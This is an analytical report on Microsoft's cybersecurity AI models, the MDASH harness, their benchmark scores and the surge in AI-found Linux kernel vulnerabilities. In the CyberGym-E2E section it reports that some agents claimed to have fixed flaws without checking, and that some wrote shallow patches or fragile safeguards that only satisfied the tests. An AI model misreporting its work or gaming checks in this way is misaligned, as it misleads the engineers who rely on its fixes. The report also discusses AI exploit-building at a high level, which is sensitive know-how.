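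Besides using a smaller model, a security system can cut costs by trying conventional tools before it calls any language model. TrendAI, a security company that competes with Microsoft, describes such a system in *Ranked First on CyberGym*. One of its tools is a fuzzer, which runs a program with many varied inputs. About 30% of the system's successful proofs needed no language model. On some tasks, a fuzzer succeeded within a minute where an AI agent would have taken 18 minutes and cost $6.

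### The 95.95% score

At the launch, Microsoft showed a chart in which MDASH scored more than ten points higher than its rivals on CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing known vulnerabilities. CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the event, lists the scores.

| System | CyberGym score in Microsoft's comparison |
|---|---|
| MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber (OpenAI) | 85.6% |
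| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in CodeMender (Google) | 83.2% |

The winning score, which Suleyman called a remarkable result, belongs to a harness with more than 100 agents and two models, one of them a large OpenAI model. The model card contains no CyberGym score for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone. The subheading of Kovacs's article, *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model*, attributes the win over Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol to the model, and only the text below it mentions GPT-5.4's part.

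To find out what the small model contributes, Microsoft would have to run the same version of MDASH with and without it. The model card instead compares scores from different versions. It says that replacing 80% of the models raised the score from 88.4% to 95.95%, but the 88.4% is from May, and the rebuilt harness had already reached 96.5% in June with the May models, before MAI-Cyber-1-Flash existed as a product. The 95.95% is about half a point below the June score, a difference of nine tasks out of 1,507.

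Halving the cost is still a real gain if a model with 5 billion active parameters can take over most of the work with almost no loss in performance. Microsoft now claims only "comparable performance" at half the cost on its product page, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, which fits the evidence better than the launch chart did.

#### The correction in August

The chart also mixed two ways of scoring. On 13 August, Suleyman and Gallot added a note explaining that 95.95% was an "any-crash" score, and gave results under two stricter rules.

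| Rule | What counts as a success | MDASH's score | Approximate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input crashes the program through any flaw | 95.95% | 1,446 |
| Target | At least one of the inputs triggers the flaw in question | 90.4% | 1,362 |
| Final submission | The one input that the agent selects triggers that flaw | 86.3% | 1,301 |

CyberGym's developers introduced the final-submission rule in July. The rule is closer to what an engineer needs, because an agent has to identify which of its attempts worked. Microsoft says it excluded doubtful crashes from its scores, which would lower them somewhat.

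A crash through another flaw may reveal an unknown vulnerability, but it is much easier to achieve. Epoch AI had found that frontier models crash the program at least 95% of the time under this rule, so 95.95% would not set MDASH apart from them.

The rival scores seem to follow a stricter rule. TrendAI's August copy of the public leaderboard lists the same 83.8% for Mythos 5 as Microsoft's chart, and TrendAI describes the leaderboard's test as requiring a crash in the old version of a program but not in the repaired one. In the original post, Suleyman and Gallot claimed a 12-point lead over Mythos. The amended post keeps the chart but drops that number and says only that MDASH outperforms Mythos on the leaderboard. The lead over Mythos 5 would be 6.6 points with the target score and 2.5 with the final-submission score, and even the 2.5-point lead assumes that Anthropic's entry followed the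 July rule.

#### Microsoft's case for judging the system as a whole

Microsoft designed the model together with MDASH and only for use inside it. The company tested it mainly as a standalone model, but the card notes that benchmark scores may be higher when it works with other models inside MDASH. Suleyman's essay argues generally that a company should tune its models, harnesses and training environments together, then choose the balance of performance and cost that suits it.

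Customers can fairly judge the product this way, because nobody can buy the model without the harness. Google's entry in the chart also ran in a larger system, its code-repair agent CodeMender. But the chart compares a whole system with single models, so it isn't good evidence of the new model's own ability.

The August leaderboard supports Microsoft's view that harnesses matter. TrendAI's own system ranked first with 97.0%, and the Chinese security company Sangfor ranked second with 93.2%. MDASH ranked fourth with 91.0%, slightly above the target score Microsoft reports. The best single model in TrendAI's selection, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 84.5%. TrendAI's system uses seven models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only 67% by itself.

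TrendAI sells security systems, so it has its own reasons to play down the models. It also reached 97% over 60 rounds of development, and its system could reuse stored inputs from earlier proofs within the same project. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the system would perform on unfamiliar code. This fits depthfirst's warning that small differences among the top scores may come from tuning for the benchmark.

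Memorisation may also have influenced the scores. Microsoft removed benchmark material from its public training data, but that data still includes the change histories of public code, which may contain fixes for the flaws used in CyberGym. The same concern applies to the rival models, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

### Perception

Microsoft launched the model and Project Perception, a platform of AI agents for security teams, at an event in San Francisco. MDASH looks for flaws in source code, while Perception covers an organisation's whole network, including its user accounts, computers, cloud services and data.

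Perception has three groups of agents:

- Red agents look for ways in which an attacker could get into the organisation's systems.
- Blue agents investigate what the Red agents and other sources report, and decide which risks matter.
- Green agents repair the weaknesses, for example by writing and installing a patch or changing a setting.

The colours come from the security profession, where a red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* notes that Google released a similar platform in May, with Red, Blue and Green agents from its security company Wiz.

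In a clinic, a Red agent might find that a receptionist's old password still opens the patient database. A Blue agent would check whether anyone outside the clinic could use it and how many records were at risk. A Green agent could then propose closing the account. The United Nations University (UNU) describes the goal as a continuous cycle that replaces the usual sequence of detection, investigation, ticket and repair.

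SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026) reports that a person must approve any action by the agents that has a large impact. Weston told Axios that Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to give the agents more independence. Microsoft calls the connections through which the agents would act on a customer's systems "actuators", but Directions on Microsoft (2026), from a firm of independent analysts, observes that officials gave no specifics about how they work.

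### How Microsoft offered the model

Perception entered public preview on 3 August, at first inside Defender. Microsoft charges for it by use, measured in Security Compute Units. According to the launch post, Perception would "soon" use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for more kinds of work, but Microsoft first used the model in MDASH.

Access to the model itself was narrower. The model card describes a private preview through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, for use only within MDASH. Customers had to pass a review and get Microsoft's approval. Axios reported that a public preview of the model would begin the following week, but the official announcement uses the term "public preview" only for Perception.

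Microsoft gave the danger of misuse as a reason for restricting access, which it had not done when it limited the preview of MDASH in May. According to the product page, Microsoft will provide the model only to "verified defenders". Inside MDASH, Microsoft runs code in sealed environments without internet access, keeps each customer's data separate and records what users do.

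## August to mid-November 2026: a surge of AI-found vulnerabilities and an interim model

While approved customers were trying out MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the number of publicly known vulnerabilities was growing quickly. In its Digital Defense Report of 1 October, Microsoft (2026) put the number of new CVEs in the first half of the year at nearly 40,000, or about 220 a day, and expected the yearly total to roughly double. AI accounts for some of this growth, but the total also depends on how software projects assign CVE numbers, and it excludes reports that turn out to be useless.

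### What the CVE counts include

If the second half of 2026 only matched the first, the year would end near 80,000 CVEs. Microsoft's projection therefore implies about 40,000 for 2025, or somewhat more if the company expects the pace to keep rising. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations had risen more steeply by May. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of flaw, but the difference in growth would make sense if the organisations with the best models and largest budgets were finding the most.

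CVEs have risen particularly sharply in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The kernel's developers published 432 in two days in July, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). By late August the kernel was approaching 2,000 CVEs per release, according to a conference slide by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its leading developers, cited in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so at that rate the kernel alone would add about 30 CVEs a day, or some 11,000 a year, about a seventh of the 80,000.

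Many of those entries describe minor problems. SC Media explains that a kernel vulnerability is any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that every fix for one can receive a CVE. Because a kernel fault can bring down the whole machine, even an obscure crash may qualify. A kernel CVE is therefore good evidence that a real bug was fixed, but weak evidence that an attacker could have exploited it. A project that assigned CVEs only to plausibly exploitable flaws would publish far fewer for the same code.

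It is unclear how many of the new CVEs were found with AI. The report that Slashdot quotes links the kernel's surge to AI models that analyse its code. SC Media treats the link as speculation, but notes that Linus Torvalds, who created and oversees Linux, had already remarked on AI-assisted bug hunting. Yearly CVE counts were already rising before models could do this work well, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

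Users have to deal with the whole list, whoever found the flaws. Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at the cloud company Akamai, argued on a security mailing list in July that reviewing and patching each kernel CVE separately was becoming impractical. An organisation could instead respond only to critical issues as they emerge, or update all its machines every week. Schaumann acknowledged that long testing procedures and contracts make this hard for large organisations. A hospital group, for example, might need a supplier's approval before changing the server that runs its appointment software.

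### What reaches the maintainers

Each part of the kernel has maintainers, developers who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. They also have to read the reports that never lead to a CVE. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" by the findings of AI bug hunters in 40 million lines of code. A report can waste their time in several ways:

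- It can be a false positive, where the reporter mistakes correct behaviour for a defect. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating False-Positive Bug Reports in the Linux Kernel*, describe this as an underexplored problem that consumes developers' effort without improving the code.
- It can concern a bug that developers have already fixed. The Linux kernel documentation says this is true of a significant part of the reports.
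- It can describe a real bug that falls outside the kernel's threat model, meaning the set of attacks the kernel is supposed to withstand.
- It can repeat what another researcher has just reported.

A tool that never raised a false alarm could still produce the other three. MDASH has a stage that merges duplicates among its own findings, but it can't detect when a researcher at another company has already reported the same bug to the maintainers.

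Such coincidences have become common enough for the kernel's developers to plan for them. In late November, Torvalds accepted a revised guide to reporting security bugs, prepared by the developer Willy Tarreau. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, according to the guide, several researchers using AI tools systematically find the same bugs at the same time, often on the same day.

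The guide therefore expands an existing rule that fixes for such bugs go through the public patch process. Keeping such a bug secret "would protect nobody", according to the guide. The reporter leaves exploit details out of the public description and sends them privately to the maintainers, along with a reproducer (a program or procedure that triggers the bug).

This departs from the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready. Secrecy helps most when only the researcher knows about the flaw, as in the appointment software example. If three researchers with similar tools find it on the same day, a criminal might find it too, and a long delay would mainly harm users.

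An experiment by OpenAI supports the developers' reasoning. An unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct Linux kernel flaws and built a working exploit for each, Kovacs (2026) reported on 5 November in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. People were already discussing a third of the flaws publicly, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. The other 630 or so were not under public discussion, though other researchers or attackers may have known about them.

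Publishing a fix early is risky because attackers can study it before users install it, but it is still better than publishing the flaw without a fix. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case of the latter on 26 October, when six Linux flaws became public. One had a working exploit, and the kernel's developers had not yet merged a fix.

#### Stricter demands on reporters

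The kernel also has a private security list, which the guide reserves for urgent bugs. These must be easy to exploit, give attackers abilities they should not have on a correctly configured production system, and threaten many users. Pogorelec reports that most messages to the list concern ordinary bugs and come from people who don't know the threat model. The security team would still rather receive a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. But reporters can skip the private list when a bug is in a file that has only one maintainer and hasn't changed in over a year, such as a driver for obsolete hardware.

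Every report must name the exact versions affected, describe the problem, its impact and what triggers it, and include a reproducer. The guide asks people who use AI to test the reproducer and any proposed patch themselves, and to stick to verifiable facts. If the reproducer fails, or the tool can't produce one, the guide advises maintainers to seriously question whether the report is valid. MDASH's prove stage is meant to produce this kind of evidence, which Microsoft had identified as its main bottleneck.

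Anyone who reports a vulnerability also has to stay available for questions. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, maintainers and the security team almost always need more information than the first message contains, and they may abandon a report if its sender responds slowly or cannot discuss the finding. Someone who forwards an AI system's output without understanding it will probably be unable to answer their questions.

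AI has also begun to do some of the repair work. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs users supply, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. When a report includes a good patch, the maintainer doesn't have to write one but still has to review it.

### FORGE Lab's 59 reports

Microsoft can find a flaw in Windows, fix it and ship the update without asking anyone outside the company. When its researchers used MDASH to look for flaws in Linux, they reported them as outsiders, and other people decided whether the findings mattered.

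The researchers belong to FORGE Lab (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation). On 7 October, the lab's head, Taesoo Kim, wrote about extending its work from Windows to the Linux kernel. In *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research*, Kim (2026) presented this as scaling up vulnerability research. Zhang published the Linux results on 11 November.

| Result | Number | Share of reports |
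|---|---|---|
| Bug reports to the kernel's developers | 59 | 100% |
| Fixes merged into the kernel | 38 | 64% |
| CVEs | 33 | 56% |
| Working exploits demonstrated | 8 | 14% |

The shares are correct only if each fix, CVE and exploit belongs to a different report. If so, maintainers accepted fixes for nearly two thirds of the reports. The other 21 could include false alarms, duplicates and bugs still under review.

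A finding goes through several steps before it leads to a merged fix. Under the kernel's rules, the reporter first checks that the bug still exists in a recent version, then writes to the maintainers of the affected code, who may ask for tests with other versions, other settings or a proposed patch. The patch often goes through several drafts. The right place for a repair can be far from the crash, which is only where earlier damage became visible. Reviewers may also point out that a patch would fail when two parts of the kernel run at the same time, or would make the code harder to maintain. Bug reports seldom mention such requirements, so neither a person nor an AI model can work them all out from the crash alone.

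Zhang therefore treats validating AI-generated findings, and then getting fixes accepted, as a separate challenge from discovery. MDASH can supply a description, a reproducer and a draft patch, but the discussion with maintainers happens outside the system, and a faster scan doesn't shorten it.

The 64% is much higher than Anthropic's early figure of 14%, the share of its reported serious flaws that maintainers had patched by 22 May. But most of Anthropic's reports were still recent then, and following up 59 reports in one large project is easier than following up hundreds across many small ones. The FORGE figure also excludes any candidates that MDASH or the researchers rejected before reporting, so it does not measure how accurate the system is by itself.

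The eight exploits let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, so at least some of the findings were serious. The remaining reports may include equally dangerous flaws, because people may not have tried to build exploits for all of them.

Two days before the Linux results, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) described bugs the lab had found in Rust code with Hyenas, its research version of MDASH. The compiler for the Rust programming language, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects most code that could mishandle memory. Programmers can mark a passage as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, but they are then responsible for making sure the code is safe.

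The lab found memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, the shared code that other Rust programs build on. Programs written entirely in the safe part of the language could trigger some of them. Bae traces the bugs to three patterns of misplaced trust in unsafe code. The work extends the evidence for Microsoft's approach beyond the C and C++ programs that dominate CyberGym, although the bugs are still memory errors rather than other kinds of flaws, such as missing identity checks.

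### How quickly attackers use new flaws

OpenAI's experiment also gives an idea of what exploits now cost. Kovacs puts the total at about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Excluding the third that people were already discussing raises the cost to about $1,900 per flaw. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to build working exploits for Firefox. Firefox and the Linux kernel are different targets, but the change is still large. Attackers cannot use an unreleased model, but at least one other developer has now caught up with Mythos Preview, as Anthropic warned in April would happen.

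According to DIGIT's *Microsoft reveals how quickly AI is weaponising vulnerabilities* (2026), Microsoft's Digital Defense Report found that the median time between the discovery of a vulnerability "in the wild" and its weaponisation has fallen to well below 24 hours. Organisations can take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems, so an attacker who is ready after a day could have a month or two to exploit them.

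This median is not directly comparable with Google's average for 2025, because Google counts from the patch and Microsoft from discovery. Like Google's figure, it probably covers only flaws that were exploited, so it does not imply that attackers will exploit most of the year's new CVEs within a day, or at all.

Over the six months before the report, Microsoft saw attackers move from using AI as an assistant to letting it direct their activity and, increasingly, carry out parts of an attack. Fully autonomous attacks were not yet the norm. To illustrate what AI systems can do, Microsoft cites a controlled evaluation in which one completed a 32-stage attack. That evaluation is probably the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview.

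Many intrusions involve no new vulnerability. DIGIT gives several figures from Microsoft's own monitoring:

- In 30% of the cases where Microsoft's experts observed how an attacker first got in, a user had run something harmful. In another 20%, the attacker had used a valid account.
- Between February and early May 2026, more than 1.1 million devices ran commands supplied by attackers in ClickFix attacks, which persuade people to enter the commands themselves. That was roughly an eightfold increase.
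- Among detections linked to the five leading CVEs that Microsoft examined, 58% involved a single vulnerability first disclosed in 2020.

A model that finds flaws in source code would do little against the first two. The remedy for the third is to install a patch that has been available for years. These figures come from Microsoft's customers and mostly predate the autumn, so they may understate the current role of newly found flaws. Still, an organisation with old software and weak passwords would probably gain more from fixing those than from adding another scanner.

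Microsoft sells products for both kinds of problem, so it has a reason to stress the urgency. Still, its figures on old flaws and stolen accounts are a reason not to expect too much from MDASH alone. Perception is more relevant to those problems because it covers a wider range, including accounts, devices and settings.

### MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash

MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash was an interim model between MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in July and MAI Cyber 2 Flash in November. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry, compares the newer model with the interim one and lists its context window as one million tokens, four times that of MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash.

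That puts the interim model's context window at about 250,000 tokens, nearly the same as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's 256,000, so the 1.1 update did not let the model process noticeably more code at once. It is unclear whether the update made the model more accurate, cheaper or less likely to refuse legitimate requests. MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash is probably the model that MAI Cyber 2 Flash will replace inside MDASH in December.

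## 17 November 2026: what MAI Cyber 2 Flash does and how it scored

Microsoft presented MAI Cyber 2 Flash at Ignite with six other in-house models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that the security model beats GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, on the CyberGym-E2E benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. The scores are 92.3% and 91.5%, a gap of about six tasks, which suggests rough parity more than a real lead. The cost difference is far larger, but it depends mostly on the list price Microsoft set for its own model.

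### What is new in the model

TrustList describes a specialist model that Microsoft built on its own security data. Of the model's three main tasks, only investigating threats is new. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* does not list it among the first model's uses.

Investigating a threat means working out what an attacker has done or is trying to do. If someone downloads 4,000 patient records from a clinic at three in the morning, an analyst has to find out whose account they used, how they got in and what else they opened. Microsoft reported scores on two benchmarks, and neither tests this ability.

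MAI Cyber 2 Flash has a context window of one million tokens, four times that of MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash. It holds about 100,000 lines of code at ten tokens a line. A typical code base in CyberGym would fill the window about four times, compared with 15 times for the first model's. MDASH can show the model larger parts of a code base at once, and an agent can keep more of its earlier steps in view during a long investigation. The code involved in a six-file flaw, like the one MDASH found in Windows in May, is more likely to fit in the window, although the model still has to connect the right lines.

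In the table, "not stated" means that TrustList's description does not give the detail.

| | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (July) | MAI Cyber 2 Flash (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Finding, ranking and repairing vulnerabilities | Finding vulnerabilities, recommending fixes, investigating threats |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Parameters | 137 billion, about 5 billion active | Not stated |
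| Base model | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Not stated |
| Training data | More than 10 trillion tokens | Microsoft's security data, amount not stated |
| Safety tests | Red team, automated attacks, outside assessor | Not stated |
| Main score | 95.95% on CyberGym, in MDASH with GPT-5.4 | 92.3% on CyberGym-E2E |
| Cost claim | Half the cost of MDASH's previous best set-up | Under 2% of GPT-6 Astra's cost per task |

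As with the first model, it is unclear how much Microsoft's security data contributed.

### How CyberGym-E2E works

Shi and colleagues at Berkeley and three other US universities built CyberGym-E2E to test vulnerability work end to end ("E2E"), from discovery to repair. An agent gets the source code of an open-source project and the tools to build and run it. It must find a vulnerability, produce an input that triggers it and write a patch. The median project has 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines, while the median repair by the projects' developers changed seven lines in one file.

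The agent gets no description of the flaw, but it is told that one exists and to look for memory errors, which makes the task easier than a real search.

The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, as in the original CyberGym, and the researchers took some of the data from CyberGym. For each flaw, they found the change that fixed it and checked that a known input crashed the program before the change but not after. An AI agent then collected tests written by the project's developers, and a human expert checked that these covered the repaired code. This process eliminated most candidates. The first version had 615 tasks, and the paper's expanded version has 920, from 139 projects. Microsoft counts 905, perhaps because it used a different version.

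The benchmark puts each answer through four checks:

1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
2. The same input no longer crashes the program after the agent's patch.
3. The project's own tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the crash caused by the known input for the original flaw.

An agent succeeds if it passes the first three checks. One that stopped the leak in the appointment software by switching off the patient search would fail the third. The fourth check shows whether the agent found the flaw the researchers had in mind. It doesn't affect success, because a project may contain several flaws and repairing any of them is useful.

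The benchmark also has an easier version, called patch-only, in which the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and the resulting crash report, and only has to write the repair. Shi and colleagues tested three models on all 920 tasks, limiting each attempt to 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10.

| Model and harness | Patch-only | Found and fixed any flaw | Fixed the original flaw too |
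|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The models could repair most flaws once they had the location of the crash, so finding flaws was harder than fixing them. When they did find and fix a flaw, it was usually not the one the researchers had chosen.

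TrustList doesn't specify which of these columns Microsoft's 92.3% belongs in. If the score uses the benchmark's normal definition of success, it compares with GPT-5.4's 65.9% and would be a large advance in a few months. If it is a patch-only score, it is about five points higher than GPT-5.4's. TrustList calls CyberGym-E2E a test of vulnerability discovery, which suggests that the score is for the full task. How success is defined matters because Microsoft's July score fell by almost ten points under CyberGym's strictest rule.

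#### Limits of the benchmark

CyberGym-E2E shares the original benchmark's limit to memory errors, and its C and C++ projects mostly read structured files or messages.

A patch can also pass all the checks without being a good repair. Shi and colleagues found a small share of "shallow" patches, which block the crash where it appears but leave the underlying mistake in place. They count these as successes but recommend that engineers review any patch an agent writes. Some agents also claimed to have fixed a flaw without checking, so the benchmark runs the code itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

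Other researchers found the same problem with harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information they supplied and whether the model could revise its work. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program. Few patches met this standard. Many covered only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile safeguard that satisfied the tests.

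The three researchers work for the password-manager company 1Password and chose difficult cases, so their results don't imply that most of the patches behind a 92.3% score are bad. But the results do mean that an engineer would have to read such patches before installing them.

### A lead of six tasks

Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its model's training data, and reported results for the other 813. A score of 92.3% is about 750 of those tasks, and 91.5% is about 744.

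A gap this small could easily come from chance. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different selection of flaws might suit one model slightly better. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks. It is 0.94 percentage points for Microsoft's model and 0.98 for GPT-6 Astra.

If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.94² + 0.98²), or about 1.35 points. The 0.8-point lead is well below that. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 1.9 points in Astra's favour to 3.5 points in favour of Microsoft's model.

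Both models presumably attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't fully independent, and only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help to rank them. If Microsoft's model solved everything that Astra did plus six more, its lead would be barely statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.03). If the models differed on eight tasks and Microsoft's model solved seven of them, the lead would not be significant (*p* ≈ 0.07). Two models from different companies probably differ on many more than eight tasks.

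The tasks also resemble one another. In the paper's version, five projects supply 329 of the 920 tasks, and a tenth of the tasks come from Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript documents. A model that understands Ghostscript's code well would gain many points, so the score is more uncertain than it would be with 813 unrelated tasks.

#### The excluded tasks

Microsoft was right to exclude the 92 tasks that its model might remember from training, but this removes about 10% of the benchmark, and the effect on the comparison is hard to judge. Microsoft can search its own training data but not OpenAI's, so GPT-6 Astra may have seen some of the 813 remaining flaws, which would help it. Microsoft's model may also have learned something from the excluded tasks that helps it with other flaws in the same projects.

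Shi and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing each model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19.4% of the earlier flaws and 18.8% of the later ones. The gap was wider for GPT-5.2, at 21.7% and 13.0%, but not statistically significant. Memorisation may therefore not matter much for the overall scores, but even a small effect could change the ranking when scores are this close. With the 92 tasks included, Astra would overtake Microsoft's model if it solved seven more of them.

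### What "less than 2% of the cost" means

TrustList lists the prices that Microsoft used for its cost comparison.

| Price per million tokens | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.10 | $10 |
| Cached input | $0.01 | $1 |
| Output | $0.50 | $50 |

Cached input is text the model processed in an earlier step. Because an agent usually sends the model the full history of its work at each step, much of its input may qualify for the lower price.

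All three prices are exactly 1% of Astra's, so Microsoft's model would cost 1% as much if both models used the same number of tokens of each kind. A cost of just under 2% is therefore consistent with Microsoft's model using up to about twice as many tokens, in the same proportions.

If Astra uses 5 million cached tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens on a task, each kind costs $5, for a total of $15. With Microsoft's model, the same tokens cost 15 cents and twice as many cost 30 cents, which is 2% of Astra's total. The mix of tokens also affects the total, because output tokens cost the most per token. If Microsoft's model used the same number of cached and new input tokens as Astra, it could produce four times as many output tokens and still cost 30 cents.

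Most of the saving thus comes from the list prices, and Microsoft set the price of its own model. Customers can't buy the model by the token, and TrustList notes that the comparison gives offline evaluation costs, not what customers pay. The low price may well reflect low running costs, since the first model used only about 5 billion parameters per token and the second may have a similar design. But without sales at that price, Microsoft's accounts can't show whether it covers those costs.

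The figure also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Astra is large and expensive, so almost any small model would look cheap beside it. A comparison with other small models would better show whether Microsoft's is unusually efficient.

#### What the price could mean for a search

At these prices, a company could afford to search its code far more often. Running an agent that read 2 million tokens and wrote 200,000 would have cost $75 with Claude Mythos Preview in April. The same run would cost 30 cents with MAI Cyber 2 Flash.

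OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel would cost $24,000 at 2% of the price. But a cheaper model might not find the same flaws, since OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that stronger models find more.

Customers' MDASH bills probably won't fall by 98%, because a large model may still do the hardest work, as GPT-5.4 did in the set-up that Suleyman and Gallot presented in July.

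### The reasoning budget and the harness

According to TrustList, one of the two models used half the other's reasoning budget on CyberGym-E2E, but its wording is somewhat ambiguous about which. If Astra had the smaller budget, it might have won on equal terms. If Microsoft's model did, its narrow win is more impressive than it looks from the scores alone.

The halved budget was probably Astra's. TrustList mentions it directly after Astra's score, and the costs fit this reading. With twice Astra's budget, Microsoft's model might use about twice as many tokens, which at 1% of the price per token would cost 2% as much. With half Astra's budget, it would probably have used fewer tokens than Astra and cost less than 1% as much, a figure Microsoft would have had good reason to advertise. This is only an inference, because a model need not use its whole budget and reasoning accounts for only part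 of the tokens.

The budget per task can greatly affect scores on this benchmark. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 0.4% of the first 615 tasks with a limit of $1 per task, 11.0% with $5, 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no limit. A model that already solves over 90% has less to gain from a larger budget, but solving six more tasks would be enough to draw level.

A dollar limit would also favour the cheaper model. At the listed prices, $10 buys 200,000 output tokens from Astra and 20 million from MAI Cyber 2 Flash. It is unclear whether Microsoft kept the paper's $10 limit. Astra's high score suggests it rarely reached any such limit, though a few such cases could explain the whole gap in scores.

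TrustList also doesn't identify the harness Microsoft used or say whether both models used the same one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 10.6% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source one. OpenHands often had the model read entire files, which used up its budget, while Claude Code searched for the relevant passages.

A harness can also help an agent recover from failure. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempt and let it start again, its success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. If Microsoft ran its own model inside MDASH but ran Astra in a simple harness, the 92.3% would be the score of a whole system, as the 95.95% was in July, although the announcement credits the model alone.

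### Why 92.3% is not a decline from 95.95%

The predecessor scored 95.95% on Wang and colleagues' original CyberGym, where the agent receives a description of the flaw and is not asked to write a patch.

CyberGym-E2E appears to be harder than the older CyberGym. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym but only 37.9% on CyberGym-E2E, or 62.6% without the cost limit. The harnesses and budgets probably differed, so these figures can't be used to convert scores from one test to the other.

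The July figure also comes from MDASH running two models, one of which was GPT-5.4, and it counts any crash as a success. To measure progress from one of its models to the next, Microsoft would have to run both on the same tasks, with the same harness and budget.

### WebExploitBench

Microsoft also reported results on WebExploitBench, which covers web applications. MAI Cyber 2 Flash scored 40.4%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, scored 38.4% with the same reasoning budget.

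The benchmark comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents it as one half of a test of attacking skill. The other half measures how far an agent can spread through a company network after breaking in.

WebExploitBench contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, including the publishing system WordPress and the online-shop software PrestaShop. Of these vulnerabilities, 56 were publicly known, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the researchers added the other 36. The agent sees only the running application, as an outside visitor would, not the source code. It must explore the site, find a weak point and demonstrate that an attack works.

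The flaw in the appointment software would fit this benchmark. An agent would have to reach the page that shows patients' records to strangers and prove it could read one. Specialists call this type of flaw broken access control, one of 17 types in the benchmark.

An automatic checker decides whether an attack worked. In a database attack, for instance, the agent must retrieve random text that the researchers hid in the database. The checker also compares the flaw's location with a list, so an agent gets no credit for a real vulnerability that is not on it. Scoring in CyberGym-E2E is more lenient on this point.

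The researchers offer three levels of help. At the lowest, the agent gets only the application's address. The next level also identifies the vulnerable pages, and the highest adds the type of flaw on each page. In the paper's tests, an agent could take up to 150 steps and two hours.

GPT-5.5, the best of the six models in the paper, solved 16.1% of the tasks at the lowest level, averaged over three attempts. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0%. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded raised its score at the lowest level to 28.2%. A score of 40.4% would therefore be a large improvement for a single attempt without hints, but a modest one with them. TrustList doesn't say which level Microsoft used or how the company counted repeated attempts.

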